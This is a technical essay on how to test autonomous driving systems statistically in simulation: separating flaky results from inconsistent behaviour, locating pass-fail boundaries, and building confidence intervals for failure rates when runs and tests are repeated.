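An evaluator could begin each test a few seconds earlier to tell whether a failure comes from a lack of history or from erratic driving. The system would drive up to the chosen position and speed with its sensors and controller already running. The evaluator could also vary the approach, for instance by having the car arrive at 15 m/s while braking in one run and while cruising in another, to measure how much the preceding driving affects the outcome and decide whether that effect is reasonable.

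### Inconsistency or flakiness?

Checking rationality means comparing verdicts from two different tests, either of which may be flaky. Suppose a driving system has a failure probability of 0.5 in a hard test and 0.2 in an easier one that gives it more room. If an evaluator runs each test once, the chance that the system passes the hard test and fails the easier one is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. That pair of verdicts would look irrational even though the system is more likely to pass the easier test.

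When verdicts vary, it makes more sense to define rationality by failure probabilities:

p(easier test) ≤ p(harder test)

A system is inconsistent in this sense if it fails more often when it has more room. Showing this requires repeated runs of both tests, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports none. How much their absence matters depends on whether the system is modular or learned.

For the 2024 study, Li and colleagues suppressed the known sources of non-determinism in the modular systems. They switched off Apollo's multithreading, made Autoware's modules run in a strict order, set the random seed of CARLA's autopilot to 1 and fixed the LGSVL autopilot's aggression setting. Apollo, Autoware and CARLA's autopilot also received positions directly from the simulator, so camera noise could not affect them. Almost all the failure rates in the 2025 paper match the 2024 results, so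 these precautions apply to those rates too. The precautions make flakiness a less likely explanation, though they do not prove that every run would give the same result if repeated.

The pattern of Apollo's failures is stronger evidence. In lane-change tests that began at 5 m/s, with the car behind at least 160 metres away, Apollo passed all 11 tests with 35 metres of free road in the other lane. It failed all 11 tests with 30 metres and all 88 tests with 40 to 160 metres. Those 88 are 3.3 percent of its lane-change tests, so they could account for most of the 3.9 percent in the table. Chance is unlikely to have produced this pattern. If each of the 33 tests with 30, 35 and 40 metres independently had a two-in-three chance of failing, this exact arrangement would occur less than once in a billion attempts.

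Flakiness cannot explain the braking differences for Apollo and Autoware in the 2024 study either, because Li and colleagues calculated the distances from the systems' own braking rules. It might explain the crash after a restart in CARLA. Repeating the uninterrupted run several times would be a useful control. If some of those runs also ended in a crash, the restart might not be the cause.

The irrational failures of the learned systems are harder to interpret. These systems drive from simulated sensor data, and in describing their test environment, the researchers mention no precautions like those for the modular systems. When Amini and colleagues reran tests, TransFuser's verdicts sometimes changed, especially on lane keeping. If a learned system had the same 5 percent chance of failing each test with ample room, its scattered failures would occur at about the rate Li and colleagues found,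 even though it would be no more likely to fail an easier test than a harder one.

A car that crashes in one of every 20 easy merges is dangerous under either explanation, but the two explanations call for different repairs. An engineer can replay a merge that LMDrive fails every time and look for what triggers the wrong decision. If LMDrive fails the merge in only one run in 20, the engineer first has to find out what differs between the runs. Repeating each suspicious pair of tests 20 times would usually distinguish the two cases.

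## Locating the line between passing and failing when runs vary

Repeated runs of two tests can show whether a driving system really does worse on the easier one. Evaluators often want to know something broader, such as how narrow the gap between two parked cars can get before the system stops driving through it safely. When runs vary, the answer depends on the failure probability p(x) at every width x. The *failure boundary* is the width at which this probability crosses one half. The term also applies to the width at which the rate of another behaviour, such as attempting the gap, crosses one half.

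### Stripes and coin flips

Suppose an evaluator runs two driving systems once at each of 20 gap widths. System A always gives the same result at a given width, but it hits a parked car at some widths and passes at others a few centimetres away. The widths at which it fails form narrow, irregular bands that together cover half the range. System B fails half its runs at every width. Both systems produce a patternless mixture of roughly ten passes and ten failures, and no analysis of those 20 verdicts can distinguish them.

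Rerunning tests at the same widths can distinguish the two systems. If the evaluator repeats ten of the tests, system A gives the same ten verdicts again, while system B has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Testing ten new widths would not help, because both systems would again produce a mix of passes and failures.

Boundary searches often assume that p(x) can only be 0 or 1. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021), for example, describes the task as finding a function that equals 1 where the system meets its requirement and 0 elsewhere. Such a function can describe system A but not system B, whose failure probability is 0.5 throughout.

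An engineer can replay system A's crashes to look for their cause, but system B may pass when one of its crashes is replayed. Confirming a repair also takes longer with system B, because it would pass five runs in a row 3 percent of the time even without a repair.

If gap widths on the road are spread evenly over the tested range, both systems fail at half of all gaps, but their failures cluster differently. Suppose ten cars with the same software meet the same badly parked van. With system A, they either all fail or all get through, while with system B about five fail. System A's failure rate also depends on the operational profile, since a very common width could fall inside a stripe or just outside it. Cars never approach a gap in exactly the same way twice, so if the stripes are narrower than that variation, system A may behave much like system B on the road.

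### Building a failure-boundary profile

Bulat and colleagues developed *failure-boundary profiles* to measure such curves. The method has five steps:

1. Vary one measured factor and keep the rest of the scene the same. The researchers built ten such families of tests, seven in CARLA and three for a warehouse robot. In one CARLA family, the free width between two parked cars shrinks from 3.64 metres to zero in 12 variants.
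2. Label each variant from measurements. A corridor counts as passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide, which is the car's body width of 1.84 metres plus 23 centimetres on each side for mirrors and clearance.
3. Run each driving system three times at every value.
4. Record whether the ego vehicle attempted the passage and whether it got through without contact. The probability of an attempt is the system's *commitment*, and the probability of a clean pass is its *competence*.
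5. Fit a curve to each and find where it crosses one half.

Measured labels avoid errors that can arise from the more common practice of checking whether an expert driver can pass. In a family where a vending machine stood partly in the lane, the rule-based expert PDM-Lite hit it in all 36 runs, although at least 2.32 metres of road were free. Labelling by the expert's results would have classed the whole family as blocked.

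For a factor that makes passing easier as it grows, such as width, the fitted curve is logistic:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x\*)))

Here x\* is the boundary, where P is one half, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. With an invented β of 10 per metre and a boundary at 2.82 metres, the system would attempt 12 percent of gaps 20 centimetres narrower than the boundary and 88 percent of gaps 20 centimetres wider.

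The logistic fit breaks down when every run fails up to one tested width and every run passes from the next width up. A steeper curve between those two widths always fits better, so β grows without limit. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) credits Albert and Anderson (1984) with proving that logistic estimates become infinite exactly when the outcomes separate this way. In that case, Bulat and colleagues report a bracket, the pair of neighbouring widths between which the outcome changes. PDM-Lite's bracket between the parked cars is 3.02 to 3.26 metres. They report no boundary if the observed pass rate never crosses one half.

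*Bootstrapping* gives an interval for a fitted boundary. A program redraws runs at random from those recorded at each width, with repeats allowed, and fits the curve again. If the three recorded runs at a width were two attempts and one stop, a redraw gives three attempts about 30 percent of the time. After many rounds, the middle 95 percent of the resulting boundaries form the interval.

### Parked cars and oncoming traffic

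The profiles distinguish systems that do not drive between the parked cars from systems that start to but fail. The table covers six of the seven driving systems. HiP-AD drives using six cameras, BridgeDrive generates its paths with a diffusion model, and SimLingo builds on a model trained on images and text.

| System | Commitment boundary (m) | Competence boundary (m) | Stops in 12 runs at blocked widths |
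|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 3.14 | 3.14 | 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 12 |
| TransFuser++ | 2.67 | 2.79 | 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 | 2.51 | 11 |
| BridgeDrive | None, always goes | 2.90 | 0 |
| SimLingo | None, always goes | 3.38 | 0 |

TFv6's commitment boundary has an interval of 2.59 to 3.06 metres. Its two boundaries are only 2 centimetres apart, so it rarely attempts a gap that it cannot get through. However, it also did not attempt the gap in 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. HiP-AD usually attempts gaps between 2.19 and 2.51 metres but usually fails to pass them cleanly. BridgeDrive and SimLingo drove at the gap even when the parked cars closed it completely. When BridgeDrive made contact, it pushed a parked car up to 55 metres.

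These boundaries change with the obstacles. SimLingo needed the widest gap between parked cars, but it passed the narrowest one, 2.44 metres, when street barriers and a vending machine formed the corridor. HiP-AD had the smallest competence boundary of the six between the parked cars and the largest, 2.85 metres, in the other corridor. A developer therefore could not quote a single minimum width for either system.

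For the left turn, the researchers compared the measured gaps in traffic with the time the ego vehicle needs to cross, plus a half-second margin. Crossing takes about two seconds from a standstill, or one second if the vehicle is already rolling. If the gap is too short even for a rolling crossing, the correct decision is to wait. In 29 such cases per system, PDM-Lite waited 13 times, TFv6 six times, BridgeDrive three times and the other learned systems never. Every system set off whenever there was time to cross from a standstill. The length of the gap apparently made no difference to whether most of the learned systems went.

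The two-second figure assumes the car's peak acceleration of about 7 m/s², which is much harder than most people accelerate. At 3 m/s², the same crossing takes about 3.1 seconds. A driving system that accelerates gently could therefore be right to wait at some gaps where the researchers expect it to go.

### Decision accuracy and driving score

Because each variant has a label, Bulat and colleagues can also score every decision as right or wrong. Their summary measure is

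decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where passing is possible + share of stops where it is not)

A car that never sets off and a car that always goes, passing cleanly wherever it can, both score 0.50. The table gives averages over the three CARLA families in which stopping is sometimes correct. For PlanT 2.0, it shows the best of the three saved versions.

| System | Driving score | Decision accuracy |
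|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 |
| TransFuser++ | 59.5 | 0.49 |

The two measures agree on the top three systems but mostly disagree on the rest. BridgeDrive is close behind PlanT 2.0 on driving score but has the lowest decision accuracy. TransFuser++ has the lowest driving score even though it stopped at every closed or blocked gap between the parked cars. Only PDM-Lite and TFv6 are clearly better than a car that never moves, since the interval for PlanT 2.0 starts at 0.50.

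The labels depend on constants the researchers chose, such as the half-second margin. When they varied that margin between zero and one second, the top two and bottom two systems kept their ranks, but the order of the systems in between changed.

Decision accuracy can still hide a dangerous change, because it gives equal weight to refusing a passable gap and driving into a blocked one. In aisles narrowed by stacked cartons, the original version of the warehouse robot stopped in all 15 runs at blocked gaps but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs at passable ones, for a decision accuracy of 0.66. After the researchers retrained the whole network on demonstrations from the other two warehouse families, it passed all 35 passable gaps and drove into the cartons in all 15 blocked runs. Its decision accuracy in these aisles fell to 0.50, but the average over all three families rose from 0.34 to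 0.50, so a developer who looked only at the average would have recorded an improvement.

### What three runs per width can hide

If a system attempts a gap half the time, three runs at that width will all agree 25 percent of the time. Results can therefore switch cleanly from all fails to all passes even when the pass rate rises gradually with width. Suppose a system passes 10 percent of runs at one width and 90 percent at the next, always fails at narrower widths, and always passes at wider ones. With three runs per width, it would fail every run at the first width and pass every run at the second 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). In those cases, the evaluator would see no sign that results at either width vary.

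Drug trials have the same problem with small samples. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) simulated trials that compare several doses. Even when the dose had no effect, outcomes separated completely in 18 percent of trials with 49 patients, 3.4 percent with 98 and none with 490. A family with 12 widths and three runs at each has only 36 runs. The paper describes a correction by the statistician David Firth that always gives finite estimates. This correction could replace a bracket with a fitted boundary in driving tests, but it could not make up for missing runs.

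Bootstrapping has a related weakness, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. If all three runs at a width were attempts, every redraw also contains three attempts, so the calculation includes no uncertainty at that width.

Bulat and colleagues also treat all runs as independent, although every width uses the same three traffic seeds. In their repeat experiment, runs with the same seed usually matched until a collision. If that holds here, the decision to go or stop, which comes before any contact, may depend mostly on the seed. If each seed had its own sharp threshold, at 2.6, 2.8 and 3.0 metres, the pooled results would look like a gradual curve but would contain three independent thresholds, not 36 independent runs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average threshold would then run from about 2.3 to 3.3 metres, while resampling the runs separately at each width would give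 a much narrower interval. Using new seeds at every width would avoid the problem.

Even taken at face value, TFv6's interval is 47 centimetres wide and includes TransFuser++'s boundary, so the data do not show which of the two attempts narrower gaps. More runs would help, but one evaluation of all seven systems takes about 220 hours on a single graphics processor, so ten times as many runs at every value would take about three months.

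### When there is no single boundary

A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so it cannot represent isolated pockets of failure like system A's stripes. TFv6's behaviour in one family of tests is a real example that does not fit. In this family, a vending machine and two waste bins stand up to 1.09 metres inside the lane on an otherwise open road, and every variant is passable. TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs. It refused even in the shallowest variants, where nothing stood in the lane, and the only variant it passed cleanly every time was the deepest.

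That looks like another case of a system failing easier tests than one it passed, but three runs are too few to be sure. If TFv6 refused about 56 percent of the time at every depth, the chance of no refusals in three runs at a given depth would be 9 percent. About one of the 12 depths would then show no refusals by chance. TFv6 could therefore resemble system B, with a refusal rate that has little to do with depth. TFv6 also refused when the lane was clear, so an intrusion into the lane is not what triggers its refusals.

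Another family of tests suggests that an object's appearance matters. The researchers placed 14 objects half a metre into the lane, one at a time, with about 8 metres of free road beside it. TFv6 drove past 12 of the objects in every run but failed to get past a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. Plotting the results against depth or width could not reveal this, because neither changed.

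In oncoming traffic, the fitted boundaries show that something is wrong. TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo crashed at long gaps as well as short ones when the researchers varied the speed of the traffic. TFv6's competence boundary was 2.87 seconds, with a wide interval from 1.54 to 6.61. More runs would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be meaningless if the system has no single boundary.

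Plotting the share of passes at each value, as Bulat and colleagues do, makes such cases visible. An evaluator can also fit a more flexible curve. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues, 2019) uses Gaussian process classification on a simulated approach to a traffic jam. This method assumes that nearby values have similar failure probabilities but lets the curve rise and fall several times. It would still miss a stripe that lies between two tested values.

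### Searching with noisy verdicts

*Bisection* takes fewer runs than testing evenly spaced values, many of which lie far from the boundary. The evaluator starts with one width that fails and one that passes, tests the width halfway between them, keeps the half in which the verdict changes, and repeats. With starting widths of 2.0 and 3.6 metres, five runs narrow the boundary's location to a 5-centimetre interval.

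Each step of bisection discards half of the remaining range based on a single verdict. If that verdict is misleading, the boundary is in the discarded half and the search never goes back. If each step has a 10 percent chance of a misleading verdict, all five steps are correct only 59 percent of the time. Bisection would end at the edge of one stripe on system A and at an arbitrary width on system B, and either result would look like an ordinary boundary.

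The risk of a misleading verdict also grows as the search nears the boundary, where passes and failures are almost equally likely. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, compare this kind of search to finding the dose of a poison that kills half a population. The simplest remedy is to run each test several times and follow the majority. At a width where the system passes 90 percent of runs, the majority of three runs is right 97 percent of the time. To be right 95 percent of the time, the evaluator needs about 65 runs at a width where the system passes 60 percent, and about 270 where it passes 55 percent, because halving the pass rate's distance from 50 percent quadruples the number of runs needed.

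That precision is rarely worth the effort. Gretta and Price accept any value whose probability is close enough to the target. On the invented curve with β = 10, the system passes between 40 and 60 percent of runs at any point within 4 centimetres of the boundary, so an evaluator who can tolerate a 4-centimetre error can stop searching within that range.

They also present a search that keeps a probability for every possible location of the boundary. It runs the next test near the middle of that distribution and shifts some probability to one side after each verdict, so later runs can correct a misleading verdict. In their experiments, this search outperformed bisection with repeated runs when there were at least a thousand candidate values. A driving test with 12 or even 100 widths has far fewer, so bisection with repeated runs remains a sensible choice.

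Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied bisection to a neural network that keeps a simulated car in its lane. They looked for pairs of similar starting states where the car stayed on the track from one and left it from the other. In one pair, the car stayed on the track when it started at about 24 km/h but left it when it started at about 27 km/h. They call such pairs inherently flaky, so they reran each pair three times and kept it if one state passed and the other failed in at least two of the reruns. After ten more repeats, they dropped only the pairs that never showed this difference again.

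That rule is lenient, which suited the goal of collecting difficult situations for retraining. After retraining, the average success rate on new tracks rose from 9 to 33 percent for one network and from 19 to 33 percent for another. But a pair that meets the rule is weak evidence of a boundary. If two states each fail half the time, and it doesn't matter which of them fails, the pair would pass the first check half the time and the second almost always. System B would therefore produce many boundary pairs even though it has no boundary.

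Searching over several factors at once takes many more runs. With 12 values per factor and three runs at each combination, one factor takes 36 runs, two take 432 and three take 5,184. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested whether bisection could reduce the number of runs. Their controller performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees. They ran all 1,152 combinations of six factors once in CARLA, and 195 runs met their criteria. They then replayed a search that starts with extreme values, bisects between differing verdicts, probes the middle of the range and explores around every pass. The search found 181 of the 195 successes with 631 runs. The other 14 were in two isolated pockets where every combination it sampled had failed.

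With one run per combination, an isolated success could be a real pocket or just luck. But two of the six factors, the time of day and how long the run continued after the manoeuvre, should not affect the outcome, so the 1,152 combinations are effectively 192 situations with six runs each. If verdicts were perfectly repeatable, successes would come in groups of six. The number of successes, 195, is not a multiple of six, and one of the missed pockets contains only two. Some nearly identical runs must have had different verdicts, so part of what the search missed may be run-to-run variation.

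Many searches for failures, including the one in *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), also judge each candidate test by a single run. One run can find a crash worth studying, but it cannot show whether the crash marks the edge of a failing region or happens once in ten runs. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) directs more tests to the edges of regions already known to be dangerous, and sometimes skips this step at random to keep the tests from clustering. This improves the choice of test values, but an evaluator must still decide how often to repeat each one. *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation* (2025) adapts both the locations it samples and the precision of each estimate. For a driving test, this could mean a few runs at widths where the result is clear and dozens where passes and failures are nearly balanced.

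## Estimating a failure probability from pass and fail verdicts

In the Apollo test where the ego vehicle sometimes cut across a waiting car, 4 of 20 runs ended in a collision. This gives an estimated failure probability of 20 percent, but another 20 runs could easily have produced two collisions or six. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on the number of runs and, if the estimate covers many tests, on how the evaluator divided the runs among them.

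### One test, run many times

If the runs of a test are independent and each fails with the same probability p, the number of failures k in n runs follows the *binomial distribution*:

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The natural estimate of p is the observed share of failures, p̂ = k/n. A *95 percent confidence interval* is a range around p̂, calculated by a method whose intervals should contain p in 95 percent of experiments.

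The textbook 95 percent confidence interval for a failure probability is the Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the fraction of the n runs that failed. It works badly with few runs. After ten passes and no failures, the interval is zero to zero, so it shows no uncertainty. A test that fails 5 percent of the time passes ten runs in a row 60 percent of the time, so a ten-run interval for that test contains the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

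The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It keeps every p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The *exact* interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly. It excludes a value of p only if that value would produce so many failures, or so few, less than 2.5 percent of the time. For Apollo's 4 collisions in 20 runs, the three methods give:

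| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Wilson | 8.1% | 41.6% |
| Exact | 5.7% | 43.7% |

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against the Wald interval for general use and notes that statisticians often recommend Wilson's. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes the exact interval as overly conservative unless n is large, and Wilson's as a compromise. The exact interval is wider than necessary, but it contains the true value at least 95 percent of the time whatever p is, so it is the safer choice for a safety claim. Wilson's is fine for describing a result.

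Bulat and colleagues use Wilson's interval when a driving system behaves the same way across a whole family of tests and there is no boundary to fit. For example, if BridgeDrive attempted the gap between the parked cars in all 36 runs, the interval for its attempt rate is about 90 to 100 percent.

### Runs without a failure

When all n runs pass, the useful figure is the largest failure probability that the passes have not ruled out. At 95 percent confidence, this is the p at which n passes in a row would still happen 5 percent of the time:

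(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all ten runs of a test, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure probability is 26 percent. When the number of runs, n, is large and all of them pass, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
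| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound of 26 percent means that ten passes are too few to rule out that the test fails a quarter of the time, not that it probably does.

Knowledge from outside the test can lower the bound. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note that Bayesian methods can sometimes give enough confidence from limited data, as long as the starting assumptions reflect what the assessor actually knows. An assessor who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely gets a bound of 24 percent after ten clean runs, which is hardly an improvement. A much lower figure would have to come mostly from the starting assumptions. Conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious version of the approach, requires only partial prior knowledge and uses the least favourable distribution consistent with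 it.

Estimating a failure rate takes many simulation runs when failures are rare. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports three weeks of simulations on a computer cluster, with two cars meeting at a junction under random starting conditions and sensor noise. In the safest of four scenarios, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 failures, a rate of about 1.5 in a million. When failures are rare, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of failures, so 1,028 failures give an error of about 3 percent. An error of 10 percent would take 100 failures, or about 69 million runs at the same failure rate. If each run took 12 minutes, as a TransFuser test did in CARLA, those runs would take nearly 1,600 years of machine time.

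### Many tests, several runs each

Evaluators usually want a failure rate for a whole kind of situation, such as left turns. Zhao and colleagues define the *probability of failure per scenario* as the chance that a randomly selected scenario makes the driving system fail. Their formula assumes each scenario either causes a failure or doesn't. When a scenario's verdict varies between runs, its failure probability p(x) replaces that yes or no, and the evaluator estimates the average of p(x) over all the scenarios the evaluator might have drawn.

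Suppose an evaluator draws K tests at random, runs each J times and averages the results. The share of failures observed in one test varies for two reasons:

- Some tests are harder than others. Let V be the variance of p(x) between tests.
- Luck affects the J runs. For a test with failure probability p, this adds a variance of p(1 − p)/J. Averaged over all tests it is W/J, where W is the mean of p(1 − p).

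The law of total variance says that these two contributions add up, so the observed share for one randomly drawn test has variance V + W/J. Averaging over K independent tests divides this by K:

variance of the mean = V/K + W/(KJ)

This has the same form as the formula for training seeds and repeated evaluations, with tests in place of seeds. Reruns reduce only the second term, so they cannot bring the variance below V/K.

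In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for robots that open doors and drawers in randomly assembled shelves. The choice of tests can matter a lot. One of their robots opened drawers in 65 percent of attempts on one small set of shelves and 100 percent on another. It made 88 attempts at drawers in total, but on only six shelves, so more attempts on the same shelves would have left most of the uncertainty about its success rate.

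If m is the average failure probability, then V + W = m(1 − m). With one run per test, the variance is therefore m(1 − m)/K, the same as in the binomial model. So an evaluator who runs every test once can use an ordinary Wilson or exact interval without knowing which tests are flaky.

### A worked example

Take a population of tests in which 90 percent never fail and 10 percent fail half the time. The true failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent. The mean of p² is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which gives:

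- V = 0.025 − 0.05² = 0.0225
- W = 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025

The evaluator can afford 1,000 runs and has to choose how to divide them.

| Tests | Runs per test | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.58 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.18 |

Running 1,000 different tests once each gives the most precise estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) derives the general rule that, for a fixed number of runs, the variance is smallest when tests are rerun only after every available test has been run. The 50 tests run 20 times each are no more informative than 100 tests run once each, which would take a tenth of the computing time.

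An evaluator who runs 100 tests ten times each and treats the results as 1,000 independent runs would report a standard error of 0.69 points, less than half the correct value of 1.58. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ = V/(V + W), measures how strongly runs of the same test resemble each other. With J runs per test, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (J − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the runs were independent. Here ρ is 0.47 and the factor is 5.3, so the 1,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as 190 independent runs would.

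All this assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to other tests of the same kind. If only these 100 tests matter, differences in their difficulty are not a source of error. The standard error is then √(W/(KJ)), or about 0.5 points, and the pooled figure of 0.69 is too large. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran language models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found both errors. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, the results could not establish which model was better in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models.

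V and W are easy to estimate once every test has at least two runs. With exactly two runs per test, the estimate of W is half the share of tests whose verdicts differ. In the worked example, two runs disagree in 5 percent of tests on average, which gives the correct value of 0.025. The estimate of V is the variance of the observed failure shares across tests, minus W/J.

The Apollo results published by Huai and colleagues give a rough estimate of ρ for driving. In their data, 10.7 percent of first runs ended in a collision, and each round of reruns reproduced between 86 and 91 percent of those collisions. The chance that a randomly chosen test crashes twice in a row, which is the mean of p², is therefore between 9.2 and 9.7 percent, so ρ is between 0.84 and 0.90. Their 61,580 runs would then give only as much information as about 7,000 independent ones, and even unlimited reruns would narrow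 an interval based on single runs by at most 8 percent. These tests came from programs that search for crashes, so the results could differ for another set of tests.

### Any failure, a majority or the mean

Instead of averaging all the runs, an evaluator could reduce each test's ten runs to one verdict and report the share of failed tests. In the worked example, the true rate is 5 percent, but the reported rate depends on the rule:

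- If any failure in ten runs fails the test, almost every flaky test fails, and the reported rate is 10 percent.
- If a test fails only when more than half its runs fail, a flaky test needs at least six failures. This happens 37.7 percent of the time, so the reported rate is 3.8 percent.
- The mean over all runs is 5 percent on average, whatever the number of runs.

The errors change with the failure probability of the flaky tests. Keeping the flaky share at 10 percent, with ten runs per test, gives:

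| Failure probability of the flaky tests | True rate | Any failure | Strict majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

If a car crashes in a fifth of its runs on one in ten left turns, a majority rule therefore hides almost all of these crashes. The problem with the any-failure rule is that it counts more tests as failed as the evaluator adds runs. A test that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 1 percent chance of failing at least once in ten runs and a 63 percent chance in 1,000. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024), a study of tests for the SAP HANA database, notes that most of the database's system tests are somewhat flaky if they run often enough. The study therefore measures how often each test fails instead of sorting tests into flaky and stable.

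Both rules can still help in deciding what to do about a particular test. But one estimates how many tests can fail at all and the other how many fail more often than not, while the mean estimates how often tests fail.

### Keeping related runs together

*Resampling by test* is a form of bootstrapping that gives an interval without separate estimates of V and W. Each redraw picks whole tests, with all J runs of each, rather than single runs. Drawing single runs would produce the same interval as pooling, which is too narrow. Zhou and colleagues draw problems first and then runs within each problem. This counts some of the run-to-run variation twice, but in the worked example it would raise the standard error only from 1.58 to about 1.65 points.

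A formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does much the same job. It starts with the ordinary variance of the mean and adds a term for every pair of results from the same group:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

Here n is the total number of results, y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different results within a group. If runs in a group tend to fail or pass together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

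Different tests can also produce essentially the same accident. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of DoppelTest, a program that generates driving tests, in which 52 of 330 generated tests ended in accidents. Only four of those accidents were distinct. The rest came from versions of the same four tests that differed only in objects irrelevant to the ego vehicle's decisions. With 52 independent accidents, one could estimate the failure rate to within about a quarter of its value, but with only four, the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of at least 2.5 in either direction.

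The right unit for resampling is therefore the largest group whose members share a cause. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of driving systems on scenes cut from recorded drives. They computed one interval by resampling single scenes and another by resampling whole recordings with all their scenes. They treated a change as real only if both intervals were on the same side of zero and a separate test was also significant. In four of the comparisons they list, the interval based on whole recordings included zero.

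Resampling cannot make up for a small number of groups. Suppose an evaluator runs only ten tests from the worked example, ten times each. There is a 35 percent chance that none of the ten is flaky, in which case all 100 runs pass and resampling gives an interval from zero to zero. The zero-failure bound for 100 independent runs is 3 percent, which is also too low, since the true rate is 5 percent. Counting the ten tests instead of the 100 runs gives a safe upper bound of 26 percent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped data, it uses a Bayesian method that models the groups explicitly.

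### When the assumptions fail

The two-level formula assumes that runs of a test are independent, that the evaluator chose the tests at random and kept them all regardless of their verdicts, and that the driving system did not change.

Runs are not independent if one affects the next, for example because the simulator stays open and keeps old data. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this kind of flakiness *statefulness* and distinguishes it from randomness that stays the same throughout. To tell them apart, it suggests the turning point test, which counts how many values in a series are higher or lower than both of their neighbours. In a series of 30 independent measurements, about 19 of the 28 inner values should be turning points. For driving tests, the evaluator would need a measured quantity such as the smallest distance to another car, because pass and fail verdicts produce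 too many ties.

The turning point test would miss a condition that all the runs shared. If an evaluator makes all ten runs of a test while the machine is busy, the measurements may look random even though the test would fail less often on an idle machine. Restarting the simulator before each run removes leftover data. Running the whole set of tests once, then again in a new order, spreads changes in the machine's load over all the tests.

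Selecting tests by their results causes a different problem. If the evaluator runs 1,000 tests from the worked example once, about 50 fail, all of them flaky. If the evaluator reruns those 50, about 25 pass. A developer who had changed the software between the two runs might think the change had fixed half the failures, even if it had no effect. Removing flaky tests from the set is just as misleading. In the example, it would lower the estimated failure rate from 5 percent to almost zero, because only flaky tests fail.

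An evaluator can choose dangerous tests and still get an unbiased estimate if the chance of choosing each one is known. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023) do this with *importance sampling*. They simulate a batch of randomly drawn situations, find those that came closest to a collision and draw more situations like them. They then weight each result by f(x)/g(x), where f(x) is how often the situation should occur and g(x) is how often they drew it.

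Suppose the evaluator in the worked example can recognise the risky tenth of tests in advance and takes half of the 1,000 tests from it. About 250 runs fail, for a raw rate of 25 percent. Weighting each risky test by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 brings the estimate back to 5 percent. The standard error falls from 0.69 to 0.27 points because more of the runs use risky tests. Many automatic searches for crashes can't use this correction, since nobody knows how likely the search was to pick each test.

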